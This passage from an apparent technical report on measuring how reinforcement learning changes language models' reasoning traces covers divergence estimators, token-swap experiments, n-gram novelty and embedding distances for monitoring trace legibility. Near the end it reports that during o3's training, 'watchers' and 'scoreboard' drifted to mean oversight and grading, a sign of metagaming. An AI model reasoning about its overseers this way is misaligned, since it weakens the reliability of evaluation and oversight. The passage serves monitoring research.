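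The choice between forward and reverse KL also matters when developers use the divergence as a training penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better mathematics results with reverse KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probably because forward KL kept the model's entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) got better results with forward KL. Its reference was a rough construction from the current model, and the forward penalty left the trained model freer to depart from that reference.

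### Exact values and sampled estimates

The KL divergence over whole traces can't be computed exactly, because the number of possible traces is unlimited. At a single position it can, because the sum covers only the vocabulary. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) sample traces from the trained model, compute the exact divergence at every position and add up the results. They prove that this estimate is unbiased and never has a higher variance than averaging the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. Unlike the log-ratio average, it also can't be negative.

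The exact calculation takes little compute. To write a token, a language model already does hundreds or thousands of multiplications for each vocabulary entry, while comparing two finished sets of probabilities takes only a few operations per entry. Storage is a bigger problem, because a 1,000-token trace and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens give 150 million probabilities per model. It is therefore better to compute each position's divergence while the models run than to save all the probabilities.

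Amini and colleagues compared the log-ratio and exact-sum methods on GPT-2, a small language model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The average divergence was 6.76 nats with both methods, but the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate was 0.16 with the log-ratios and 0.11 with the exact sums, so the log-ratio method would need about twice as many samples for the same precision.

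Often a researcher has only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the trace. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators for this case. For a token $w$ sampled from the trained model, let $r=q(w)/\pi(w)$. In the "so" example, $r$ is 0.667 for "so" and 4 for "let", and the true divergence is 0.226 nats:

| Estimator | Formula | Value for "so" | Value for "let" | Mean | Standard deviation |
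|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $-\ln r$ | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.226 | 0.538 |
| $k_2$ | $\frac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2$ | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.170 | 0.264 |
| $k_3$ | $(r-1)-\ln r$ | 0.072 | 1.614 | 0.226 | 0.462 |

$k_1$ is the log-ratio. Its mean is correct, but individual values vary widely and can be negative. $k_2$ is never negative and varies less, but here its mean is 25% too low. $k_3$ adds $r-1$ to $k_1$. This term averages to zero over the trained model's samples and tends to be high when $k_1$ is low, so it cancels some of the noise without changing the mean.

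Schulman measured the bias and standard deviation of each estimator for two bell curves of equal width, first almost overlapping and then further apart. All values are relative to the true divergence:

| Estimator | Bias at 0.005 nats | Standard deviation at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Standard deviation at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $k_2$ | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
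| $k_3$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The small-divergence case matters more for RLVR because most positions barely change. With 1,000 independent tokens, each with a KL of 0.005 nats, the standard error of $k_1$ would still be about 63% of the true value, compared with 4.5% for $k_3$.

Schulman concludes that $k_3$ looks strictly better than $k_2$, because it is unbiased and, at the larger divergence, varies slightly less. But $k_3$ can fail badly when the trained model has nearly stopped writing something that the reference writes often. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.0001. Then $r$ is 5,000 and $k_3$ is about 4,990 for that token. The token appears only once in 10,000 samples, so most estimates don't include it and a few are very large. In the film-review experiment, where Amini and colleagues applied $k_3$ to whole reviews, it gave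 a mean of 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the wrong mean to numerical instability in computing $r$.

All these estimators assume that the tokens are sampled from the trained model's own probabilities. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, $k_3$ stays non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 or cutting off unlikely tokens breaks this assumption, because the text is no longer sampled from the recorded probabilities.

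### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each model with the average of the two. With $m=\frac{1}{2}(\pi+q)$ at a given position,

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

In the "so" example, the probabilities in $m$ are 0.75 and 0.25. The two KL terms are 0.072 and 0.054 nats, and the JS divergence is 0.063 nats.

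*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, gives three reasons for preferring JS divergence. It doesn't depend on which model comes first. It can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other allows, whereas KL divergence can become infinite. Cutting off unlikely tokens often creates such zeros.

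The upper limit makes JS divergence less useful for studying strange language, because the measure hardly reflects how improbable a word is under the reference. The very odd word in the table of directions has a JS divergence of only 0.036 nats, less than the 0.063 for the ordinary shift towards "so". If the odd word were a million times less likely still under the reference, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ would rise from 1.056 to 2.438 nats, while the JS divergence would stay at 0.036. JS divergence is good for finding positions where the models make different choices.

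JS divergence also doesn't split into per-position terms as neatly as KL. Meng and colleagues prove that an exact split requires weighting the two models unequally, according to how likely each was to write the prefix. Adding up ordinary JS values over a long trace can give a total far above 0.693 nats, the maximum JS divergence between whole traces. The per-position values are therefore better treated as a distribution over positions than as parts of a total.

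### Where RLVR changes the model

Meng and colleagues compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with two models that others had trained from it with RLVR. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows a token's probability to rise further in one update. The other used SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe. The RL-trained models wrote 32 responses to each AIME 2024 and 2025 problem. At each position, Meng and colleagues gave the pretrained model and the RL-trained model the same prefix and computed the JS divergence between their next-token probabilities.

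On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Of two DAPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the one with the tighter limit on probability increases had fewer divergent positions, but the divergences there were larger.

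Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the high initial divergence to choosing an approach, and the later rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses were much less regular, with isolated spikes throughout.

Divergent positions were often function words, words about reasoning or pieces of equations, while numerals and operators were common where the models' predictions agreed. But the word alone doesn't predict divergence. "The" was among the most frequent words at divergent positions, yet the predictions agreed in most places where it appeared.

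Even where the two models' predictions differed, the RL-trained model's most probable token was usually one the base model also ranked highly. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, that token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave it a probability below 0.01 in about 5% of cases for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL.

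These figures probably understate rare vocabulary. In the main experiments, the models sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, so an odd word with a probability of 0.1 would usually not have appeared. Meng and colleagues also report sparse changes on training problems, where they sampled without a cut-off. Even so, 5% of the divergent positions could amount to several tokens in every thousand, and a probability just under 0.01 is not unusual for an ordinary word.

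During training, a small set of token positions also accounted for a growing share of the change. Meng and colleagues scored the final outputs of a 7-billion-parameter DAPO model with its earlier checkpoints and found that the 95th and 99th percentiles of JS divergence rose faster than the lower percentiles.

SFT made Qwen2.5-32B diverge from the base model at many more positions, throughout the response, and more often favor tokens to which the base model gave low probability. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned it for five passes over 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Part of the divergence presumably comes from copying another model's style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm.

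### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay close

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on its own current outputs, so each update can only strengthen or weaken things the model already writes. SFT trains the model to imitate examples from elsewhere, which may be far from anything it would have written.

The theory starts from sampling the base model, discarding every wrong answer and keeping the rest in their original proportions. Of all the models that always answer correctly, the resulting model has the lowest divergence from the base model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$. This divergence equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the base model's success rate on the problem. It is 0.69 nats over the whole trace if the base model solves the problem half the time, and 4.6 nats if it solves it once in a hundred attempts.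 Over 1,000 tokens, even the second figure averages less than 0.005 nats per token, so in principle a model can become much more accurate with very little divergence per token.

Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, converges to this closest solution among those the model can represent. That solution would keep all correct approaches in their original proportions, but Nguyen and colleagues found that in practice GRPO strengthened common approaches at the expense of rarer ones.

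Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for GRPO and SFT. Although GRPO had no KL penalty, it kept more of the model's earlier abilities than SFT at the same accuracy on the new task. On the chemistry questions, they also tested a simplified on-policy method that learns only from correct answers, and an offline method, SimPO, that also learns from wrong ones. Both on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with less divergence than SFT or SimPO, which suggests that the lower divergence comes from learning from the model's own outputs rather than from mistakes.

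Divergence on the new task also predicted how much the model forgot. The best predictor was $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, which grows when the model gives low probability to outputs the base model favours. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, SFT on examples chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so SFT doesn't have to move a model far from the base.

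None of this guarantees readable traces. *RL's Razor* describes where RLVR tends to take a model, but Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR permits a model to drift without limit and lose no reward. Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models with only 3 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the pattern holds at the scale of frontier models. Even when the total divergence is small, a trace can contain an unintelligible word or two.

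### Swapping tokens between the models

A position can have a high divergence without affecting the answer. To test whether divergent positions matter, Meng and colleagues had one model write the response and computed its JS divergence from the other model at every step. Wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 for the Qwen models, they drew the next token from the other model, and the first model then continued from the new text. The counts below exclude swaps in which both models chose the same token.

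| Problems | RL recipe | Model writing most of the text | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL-trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL-trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
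| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.53%) | about 5% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL-trained | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.47%) | about 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL-trained | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to that of the SimpleRL model, or to remove the SimpleRL model's advantage. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, so the improvement didn't depend on a single token. The swapped-in base tokens mostly looked plausible, and a reader would often have regarded them as interchangeable with the tokens they replaced, but the two choices led to different continuations.

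Replacing tokens at random doesn't work nearly as well. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from the same Alibaba team, compared ways of choosing which of the base model's tokens to replace on AIME 2024. Choosing by KL divergence recovered the RL-trained model's accuracy with fewer replacements than choosing by entropy. The best criterion was the signed difference $\ln\pi(w)-\ln q(w)$ for the token the base model had just written. Replacing the tokens with the most negative values, which training had made much less likely, recovered that accuracy by changing only about 10% of the text.

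This signed difference is the same quantity as $k_1$. Its average estimates $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ on the trained model's traces and $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ on the base model's traces. The KL divergence at a position doesn't depend on which token the model then writes. The paper found nearly identical KL histograms for traces by the base and RL-trained models, but the signed difference separated them clearly.

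*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar sparsity in four pairs of Qwen models on the MATH-500 problems. On the base model's responses, the base and RL-trained models' top token choices differed at 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The RL-trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five. The paper's text reports no exceptions, but its table shows them at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The higher rate would be 12 tokens in a 10,000-token trace.

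Akgül and colleagues also report that replacing the base model's token with the RL-trained model's at every disagreement reproduced the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly. This had to happen because both models always took their most probable token, so these replacements produce the RL-trained model's own response. A more informative test used the RL-trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was high, without checking whether the models disagreed. This matched the RL-trained model's accuracy for one of the four model pairs and recovered part of the improvement for the others, while random substitutions gave no improvement.

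### What to report besides the mean

Very different changes can produce the same average divergence. Each row below describes a 1,000-token trace with a total divergence of 20 nats, and the last column gives an example of a change that would produce the divergence at a single position.

| Where the divergence falls | Mean per token | Example of the change at one position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 positions at 1.0 nat, none elsewhere | 0.02 | The model always writes a word that the reference would choose 37% of the time |
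| All 1,000 positions at 0.02 nats | 0.02 | The model chooses a word 60% of the time instead of 50% |
| 2 positions at 10 nats, none elsewhere | 0.02 | The model always writes a word that the reference would choose once in 22,000 times |

The first trace might take a different approach to the problem, but the reference model could easily have produced each word in it. A reader would probably notice nothing unusual in the second. Only the third contains words that might make a reader pause.

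The median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the maximum of the per-position divergence distinguish these cases. The share of the total that comes from the most divergent 2% of positions also distinguishes them: it is 100% in the first and third traces and 2% in the second. These statistics require the exact divergence at each position, because a single $k_1$ or $k_3$ value is too noisy to show whether the models differ there.

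Recording the reference model's rank and probability for each token at the most divergent positions also helps distinguish strange vocabulary from a better choice of method, since either can cause a large divergence at a few positions. The reference would usually rank these tokens first or second in the first trace and far lower in the third. In the swapping experiments, the divergence mostly reflected a better choice of method. The RL-trained models solved many more problems by choosing different tokens at a small share of positions, usually ones that were already likely under the base model.

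## Word frequencies and n-gram novelty

A few strange words barely change a trace's average surprisal or divergence, but they stand out in a list of words that a model uses more often than it used to. Making that list requires only the traces and some text to compare them with, so researchers can make it even when a developer releases no weights or probabilities. However, counts include little or no context, which causes most of their failures.

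### How much more often a word appears

Suppose a word occurs $a_w$ times in $A$ words of traces and $b_w$ times in $B$ words of reference text. The smoothed ratio of its relative frequencies is

$$r(w)=\frac{(a_w+\alpha)/(A+\alpha V)}{(b_w+\alpha)/(B+\alpha V)}$$

The constant $\alpha$ keeps the ratio finite when the word is missing from the reference text. $V$ is the number of distinct words, and including it makes the smoothed frequencies add up to 1.

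The table below assumes a million words each of traces and reference text, so the totals cancel. The trained model writes "lantern" 40 times. The reference model writes it twice per million words on average, but a particular sample might contain it twice, once or not at all.

| Word | Count in traces | Count in reference | Ratio, no smoothing | Ratio, α = 0.5 | Ratio, α = 10 | Extra uses per million |
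|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 40 | 2 | 20 | 16.2 | 4.2 | 38 |
| lantern | 40 | 1 | 40 | 27.0 | 4.5 | 39 |
| lantern | 40 | 0 | infinite | 81.0 | 5.0 | 40 |
| a misspelling | 3 | 0 | infinite | 7.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| wait | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4,000 |

The first three rows describe the same habit and differ only by chance. If the uses are independent, about one reference sample in seven will not contain "lantern". Light smoothing still leaves a fivefold range. Heavy smoothing gives steady values and moves the misspelling down the list, but it reduces a real twentyfold increase to a fourfold one. More reference text is a better solution, since 100 million words would contain about 200 uses of "lantern".

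Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) used this approach on 14.4 million biomedical abstracts in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*. They compared each word's frequency in 2024 with a projection from 2021 and 2022, and reported both the ratio and the difference. The ratio highlights rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, while the difference highlights common words such as "potential", which appeared in an extra 4.5% of all abstracts.

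Kobak and colleagues kept only words that appeared in more than one abstract in 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024. This removes misspellings but keeps words that were almost unknown before. For reasoning traces, the minimum should likewise apply to the traces, because a minimum on the reference text would delete the new vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues also counted the abstracts containing a word, not its total uses. Counting traces the same way prevents one looping output from dominating the list, although long traces are more likely to contain any given word.

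A high ratio can reflect a change of subject. The ratio for "Zika" reached 40.4 in 2017, well above the ratio for "delves". Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted 829 words by hand into content words and style words. The surplus words were almost all content words during the Covid pandemic and almost all style words in 2024. With reasoning models, giving the trained and reference models the same prompts removes most differences of subject before any sorting.

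### N-gram novelty and the choice of n

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, or in some papers words. N-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that occur nowhere in a reference corpus $C$. For a trace $z$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{nov}_n(z)=\frac{\#\{t:\;z_t z_{t+1}\dots z_{t+n-1}\notin C\}}{T-n+1}$$

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, give an example that treats letters as tokens, with "hello" and "world" as the corpus and "lloyd" as the text. Novelty, the share of the text's sequences that don't appear in the corpus, rises with sequence length. One of the five letters is new (20%), as are two of the four pairs (50%), two of the three triples (67%) and both four-letter sequences (100%).

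Whether a model's text appears more or less novel than human text can depend on $n$, so reporting novelty for a range of $n$ is better than relying on one arbitrary value. Merrill and colleagues had Pythia-12B, an open model, write 500 texts of 1,000 tokens, then searched its training corpus, the Pile, for every n-gram in those texts. They did the same for scientific papers and Reddit posts written after the Pile was collected. They found that 8% of Pythia's two-token sequences were new, compared with 5% of those in the human text. For ten-token sequences, the figures were 93% for Pythia and 98% for the human text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) had found the opposite pattern in smaller models, whose text was less novel than human text in short sequences and more novel in long ones. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and their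 training data may explain the difference.

Sampling settings affect this measure, as they do perplexity. Lowering Pythia's temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the share of its ten-token sequences that were novel from 93% to 71%.

### Corpus size and trace length

A larger corpus makes the same text look less novel. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, scored a fixed set of reference solutions to practical puzzles against two corpora, the Pile and Dolma. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes a search engine for n-grams, gives their sizes as 380 billion and 3 trillion tokens, respectively.

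| Sequence length | New to the Pile | New to Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 35.9% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| 6 | 90.5% | 80.3% |

The corpora also differ in content, so size may not explain the whole gap. Padmakumar and colleagues chose these lengths because almost all shorter sequences occur in the training data, while almost none of the longer ones do.

Trace length affects measured novelty because stock phrases take up a larger share of a short trace. Suppose every trace contains 50 tokens of familiar opening and closing phrases, and 60% of the sequences in the rest are new. A 100-token trace then has a novelty of about 30%, and a 1,000-token trace about 57%, even though the model reasons the same way in both.

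Repetition lowers perplexity, but it can raise n-gram novelty. A reference model gives a phrase a higher probability if it appeared earlier in the trace, whereas repeating a phrase doesn't add it to the corpus. Suppose half the n-grams in a trace's first 500 tokens are new, and the rest of the trace is a new 20-token sentence repeated 25 times. Novelty is about 75% if the researcher counts every occurrence, and about 52% if each distinct n-gram counts once.

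### Which text to compare with

Web text is the closest available approximation to everything people have written, so if a sequence is absent from it, probably few people have used that wording. But many odd short phrases occur somewhere in trillions of tokens, perhaps in a poem or a badly translated manual, and a single occurrence makes a phrase count as familiar. Human comparison text can also overlap with the corpus. Merrill and colleagues found that 25% of the documents in the Pile's own held-out set shared a 50-token sequence with its training set, so they used text written later.

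Comparing new traces with the supervised example traces shows what reinforcement learning added to the style that developers taught the model. The example corpus is small, often tens of thousands of traces, so most five-token sequences in a new trace will be missing from it even if the model imitates the examples closely. Shorter sequences work better. Researchers can hold out some examples and score them against the rest to estimate how much novelty to expect without drift.

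Fresh samples from the frozen model on the same prompts are the best reference corpus for isolating the effect of training, because they share the problem's names, numbers and subject with the traces. The baseline is the novelty of a held-out batch of the frozen model's traces, measured against the same corpus. If the baseline is 40% and the trained model's traces have a novelty of 55%, only the extra 15 percentage points count as a change. Novelty could also fall below 40% if training has narrowed the model to its most common solutions, even though some strange words have appeared. Adding samples to the corpus lowers both figures, so comparisons between checkpoints should use the same corpus.

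### The Creativity Index and longer reinforcement learning

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) combines many sequence lengths into one score, the Creativity Index. The index sums, over a range of minimum lengths $L$, the share of a text's words that are not part of any matching sequence of at least $L$ words. One version accepts only exact matches, and another also accepts close paraphrases.

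Lu and colleagues compared fiction written by three models before and after RLHF, checking it against 900 million web documents. RLHF lowered the Creativity Index by 30.1% on average when only exact matches counted, but by only 8.9% when paraphrases also counted. This suggests that the wording became much more conventional, while the content changed less. They speculate that the models had learned the styles people prefer.

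Padmakumar and colleagues found the opposite change. Five-token novelty in poetry rose from 41.3% for a base OLMo model to 70.5% for its instruction-tuned version, and it also rose on their other two tasks. They suggest that their results may differ from those of Lu and colleagues because they searched the model's own training data instead of a web corpus. The tasks and training methods also differed, and Padmakumar and colleagues tested only one pair of models.

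Liu and colleagues applied the Creativity Index to reasoning traces in their 2025 paper on ProRL, the model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning that *The Invisible Leash* also examined. They measured the traces' overlap with Dolma and reported that the index rose with longer training. This suggests that longer RL can produce less familiar wording, but the novelty could come from new methods, unusual notation or garbled sentences. The rise is also compatible with the falling perplexity that Nguyen and colleagues observed in other models, because a sequence can be absent from a corpus and still be easy to predict.

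The absolute level of the index is hard to interpret because Dolma is not the model's own training corpus. Lu and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4, whose training data was newer than their web corpus and partly private, so they built a corpus from the outputs of three other recent models. Measured against that corpus, human novelists scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4.

### Does novelty track quality?

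The most direct test so far uses fiction. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers whether expressions in passages by people and language models made sense on their own, made sense in context and seemed original. The researchers called an expression creative if it met all three conditions, and measured its novelty by how improbable it was according to n-gram counts from the OLMo models' training data.

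The writers did not rate the most novel quarter of expressions as creative in about 91% of judgements, partly because they gave that rating in only 7% of all judgements. Novelty still had some predictive value, since a rise of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds that an expression was rated as creative.

The result on whether expressions made sense in context is more relevant to legibility. Novelty had no detectable effect on this in human writing. In text by OLMo-2, each standard deviation of extra novelty lowered the odds that an expression made sense by about 38%, compared with about 16% for the older OLMo model. Unfamiliar wording may therefore be a stronger sign of poor legibility in a model's text than in a person's. However, neither model was a reasoning model, and judging whether a phrase fits in fiction is different from following a calculation.

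Padmakumar and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they raised the temperature of an OLMo model from 0.5 to 2.0. The share of new n-grams kept rising, but quality ratings fell sharply above a temperature that varied by task. GPT-4o gave the ratings, which correlated moderately with human ratings.

*ExTra* (2026) tested novelty as a training reward for reasoning. Rewarding novelty in an embedding, a vector that represents a text's meaning, gave better results than rewarding new four-token sequences, by 1 percentage point with a single attempt and 5 points with 16. The paper's explanation is that a model can earn the four-token reward by rephrasing a solution it has already found.

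### Cheap surface counts

Some changes can be measured without a reference corpus, although the frozen model's traces are still needed as a baseline. Unicode assigns every character a script, so a short program can compute the share of Chinese or Cyrillic characters in an English trace. DeepSeek used a similar measure, the share of words in the target language, as a reward for keeping R1 to one language. The program should exclude Greek letters in formulas and foreign text quoted from the prompt. Detecting a switch from English to French requires a language classifier, because both languages use the Latin script.

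Dropping function words, such as "the", "of" and "is", is a sign of compressed writing. Function words make up 8 of the 14 words in "The sum of the digits is 12, so the number is divisible by 3", but only 1 of the 6 in "Digit sum 12, divisible by 3". Both versions are easy to follow, so a falling share of function words indicates shorthand but not necessarily a loss of legibility. Equations also lower the share, so it is best measured on prose alone.

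To measure repetition, the researcher can compute the share of a trace's 20-token sequences that appeared earlier in the same trace. This measure detects loops but not ordinary repetition of short phrases such as "we need to find". A long equation copied out before each step still counts as repetition.

Researchers also count words that suggest particular reasoning habits. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked words such as "wait", "however" and "verify" across two stages of training. Between the stages, "python" became more frequent and "re-check" less frequent, which the paper interprets as a shift towards checking results by writing code. Such counts have no simple relation to quality. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) discards training traces with more than ten transition words because that many suggest that the model keeps overturning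 its conclusions. Yet the models that used the fewest transition words after training were less accurate than those trained with the paper's method.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) counted reasoning steps, because a word like "check" may appear without any checking. They split traces into passages of 80 to 250 tokens and trained a classifier to give each passage one of nine labels, such as planning, computing, checking or backtracking. They applied it to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that they had trained on logic puzzles, first with SFT and then with RL. The table shows the average number of passages per trace on a set of hard mathematics problems.

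| Label | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Check | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Hypothesise | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtrack | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 23% to 29%. N-gram novelty over these labels would not have detected most of the change in the table, because every label was already in use and only the frequencies changed. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that RL changed how often existing kinds of reasoning appeared but did not produce new ones. However, the classifier had a fixed list of nine labels, so it could only have labeled a new kind as "other" or as a familiar one.

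### What the counts get wrong

New numbers and names make harmless text look novel. The line "4,817 × 36 = 173,412" may appear nowhere on the web, but anyone can check it. Replacing every number with one placeholder and every name with another, in both the traces and the corpus, removes most of this effect. Researchers should report novelty with and without the replacement, because it also hides garbled numbers, which readers would want to know about.

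A proof that nobody has written before must contain new sequences of words and symbols, however clearly the model explains it. N-gram novelty therefore can't distinguish correct new mathematics from nonsense. Someone who understands the subject has to read the proof to tell.

The n-gram measure can also miss strange words. Five such words in a 1,000-token trace affect at most 25 five-token sequences, or 2.5% of the total, which is easy to overlook when more than half the sequences are already new. Frequency ratios are better at finding these words if the model uses them often enough.

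Neither measure shows that an ordinary word has taken on a new meaning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to mean oversight and grading during o3's training. The words also became more frequent, so a frequency ratio might have flagged them, but the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot the change in meaning.

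## Embedding distance from reference traces

Word counts treat a paraphrase as new text. "The total is 12" and "Adding these gives 12" have no two-word sequence in common, although they mean the same thing. An encoder is a model that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), and it gives such sentences similar vectors. Distances between vectors can help to show whether the content of a model's traces has changed or only the phrasing. The main weakness is that encoders learn mostly from human writing, so their vectors for gibberish are hard to predict.

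### From a trace to a vector

A sentence encoder computes a vector for every token in its input and combines these into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually scale each text's vector to length 1. The cosine distance between two such vectors $u$ and $v$ is then $1-u\cdot v$, which is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

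Long traces don't fit into many encoders. BGE-large, a widely used one, accepts at most 512 tokens, and software usually cuts off the rest. The vector for a 10,000-token trace would then describe only the first 5%. That opening isn't representative, since Meng and colleagues found that token-level divergence from the base model was highest there. Splitting the trace into chunks and embedding each one is better. Averaging the chunk vectors gives a single vector per trace, but one garbled chunk hardly affects an average over 40.

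### Comparing two sets of vectors

For one prompt, let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be the vectors of the reference traces and $g_1,\dots,g_m$ those of the new traces, with means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$. The simplest comparison is the cosine distance between the means, which measures how far the average trace has shifted:

$$d_{\text{mean}}=1-\frac{\mu_r\cdot\mu_g}{\lVert\mu_r\rVert\,\lVert\mu_g\rVert}$$

Nearest-neighbour distance measures whether each new trace has a close match among the reference traces:

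$$d_{\text{NN}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\min_i\,(1-g_j\cdot r_i)$$

Swapping the two sets measures whether the trained model has stopped writing something that the reference model writes.

Fréchet distance, common in research on image generation, approximates each set by a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, so it reflects differences in spread as well as position:

$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

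*Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (2022) applies this formula to text by replacing the image encoder with MiniLM, a small language encoder.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't assume a bell curve. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(r,r')}+\overline{k(g,g')}-2\,\overline{k(r,g)}$$

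The bars denote averages over pairs. A common choice for the similarity is $k(a,b)=\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar.

Finally, a researcher can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and test it on traces it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of traces from each set, 50% accuracy means the classifier found no difference.

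These measures can disagree. Suppose the vectors have two numbers and the reference model uses two methods equally often, one at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). The table gives the results for three hypothetical trained models, with $\sigma=1$ and the best possible classifier.

| Trained model | Distance between means | Nearest neighbour | Fréchet | MMD² | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the first method | 0.293 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.316 | 75% |
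| Always uses a blend, at (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.293 | 0.586 | 0.192 | 100% |
| Matches the reference, except for 2% of traces at (−1, 0) | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.0005 | 51% |

The distance between means is zero for the blend, and nearest-neighbour distance is zero for the model that has narrowed to one method. The 2% of odd traces barely change any of the five measures. However, each of those traces has a nearest-neighbour distance of 1, so sorting the traces by that distance would put them first for someone to read. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) points out that a Fréchet distance reduces the comparison to one number that doesn't locate the difference, so it can't be used to sort traces this way.

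### Matched prompts, equal lengths and split halves

As with perplexity, the researcher should run both models on the same prompts and compute distances within each prompt before averaging. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026), which measures how varied a model's traces are, compares only traces from the same question. Fréchet distance is hard to compute within a single prompt because it requires estimating a covariance matrix. For BGE-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors, that matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred traces. The researcher can pool traces from many prompts by first subtracting each prompt's reference mean from its traces.

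The researcher also needs to control for trace length, because an average over many chunks varies less than an average over a few. Longer traces therefore tend to look more alike even if the language is the same. To control for this, they can take the same number of chunks from every trace, at the start, middle and end.

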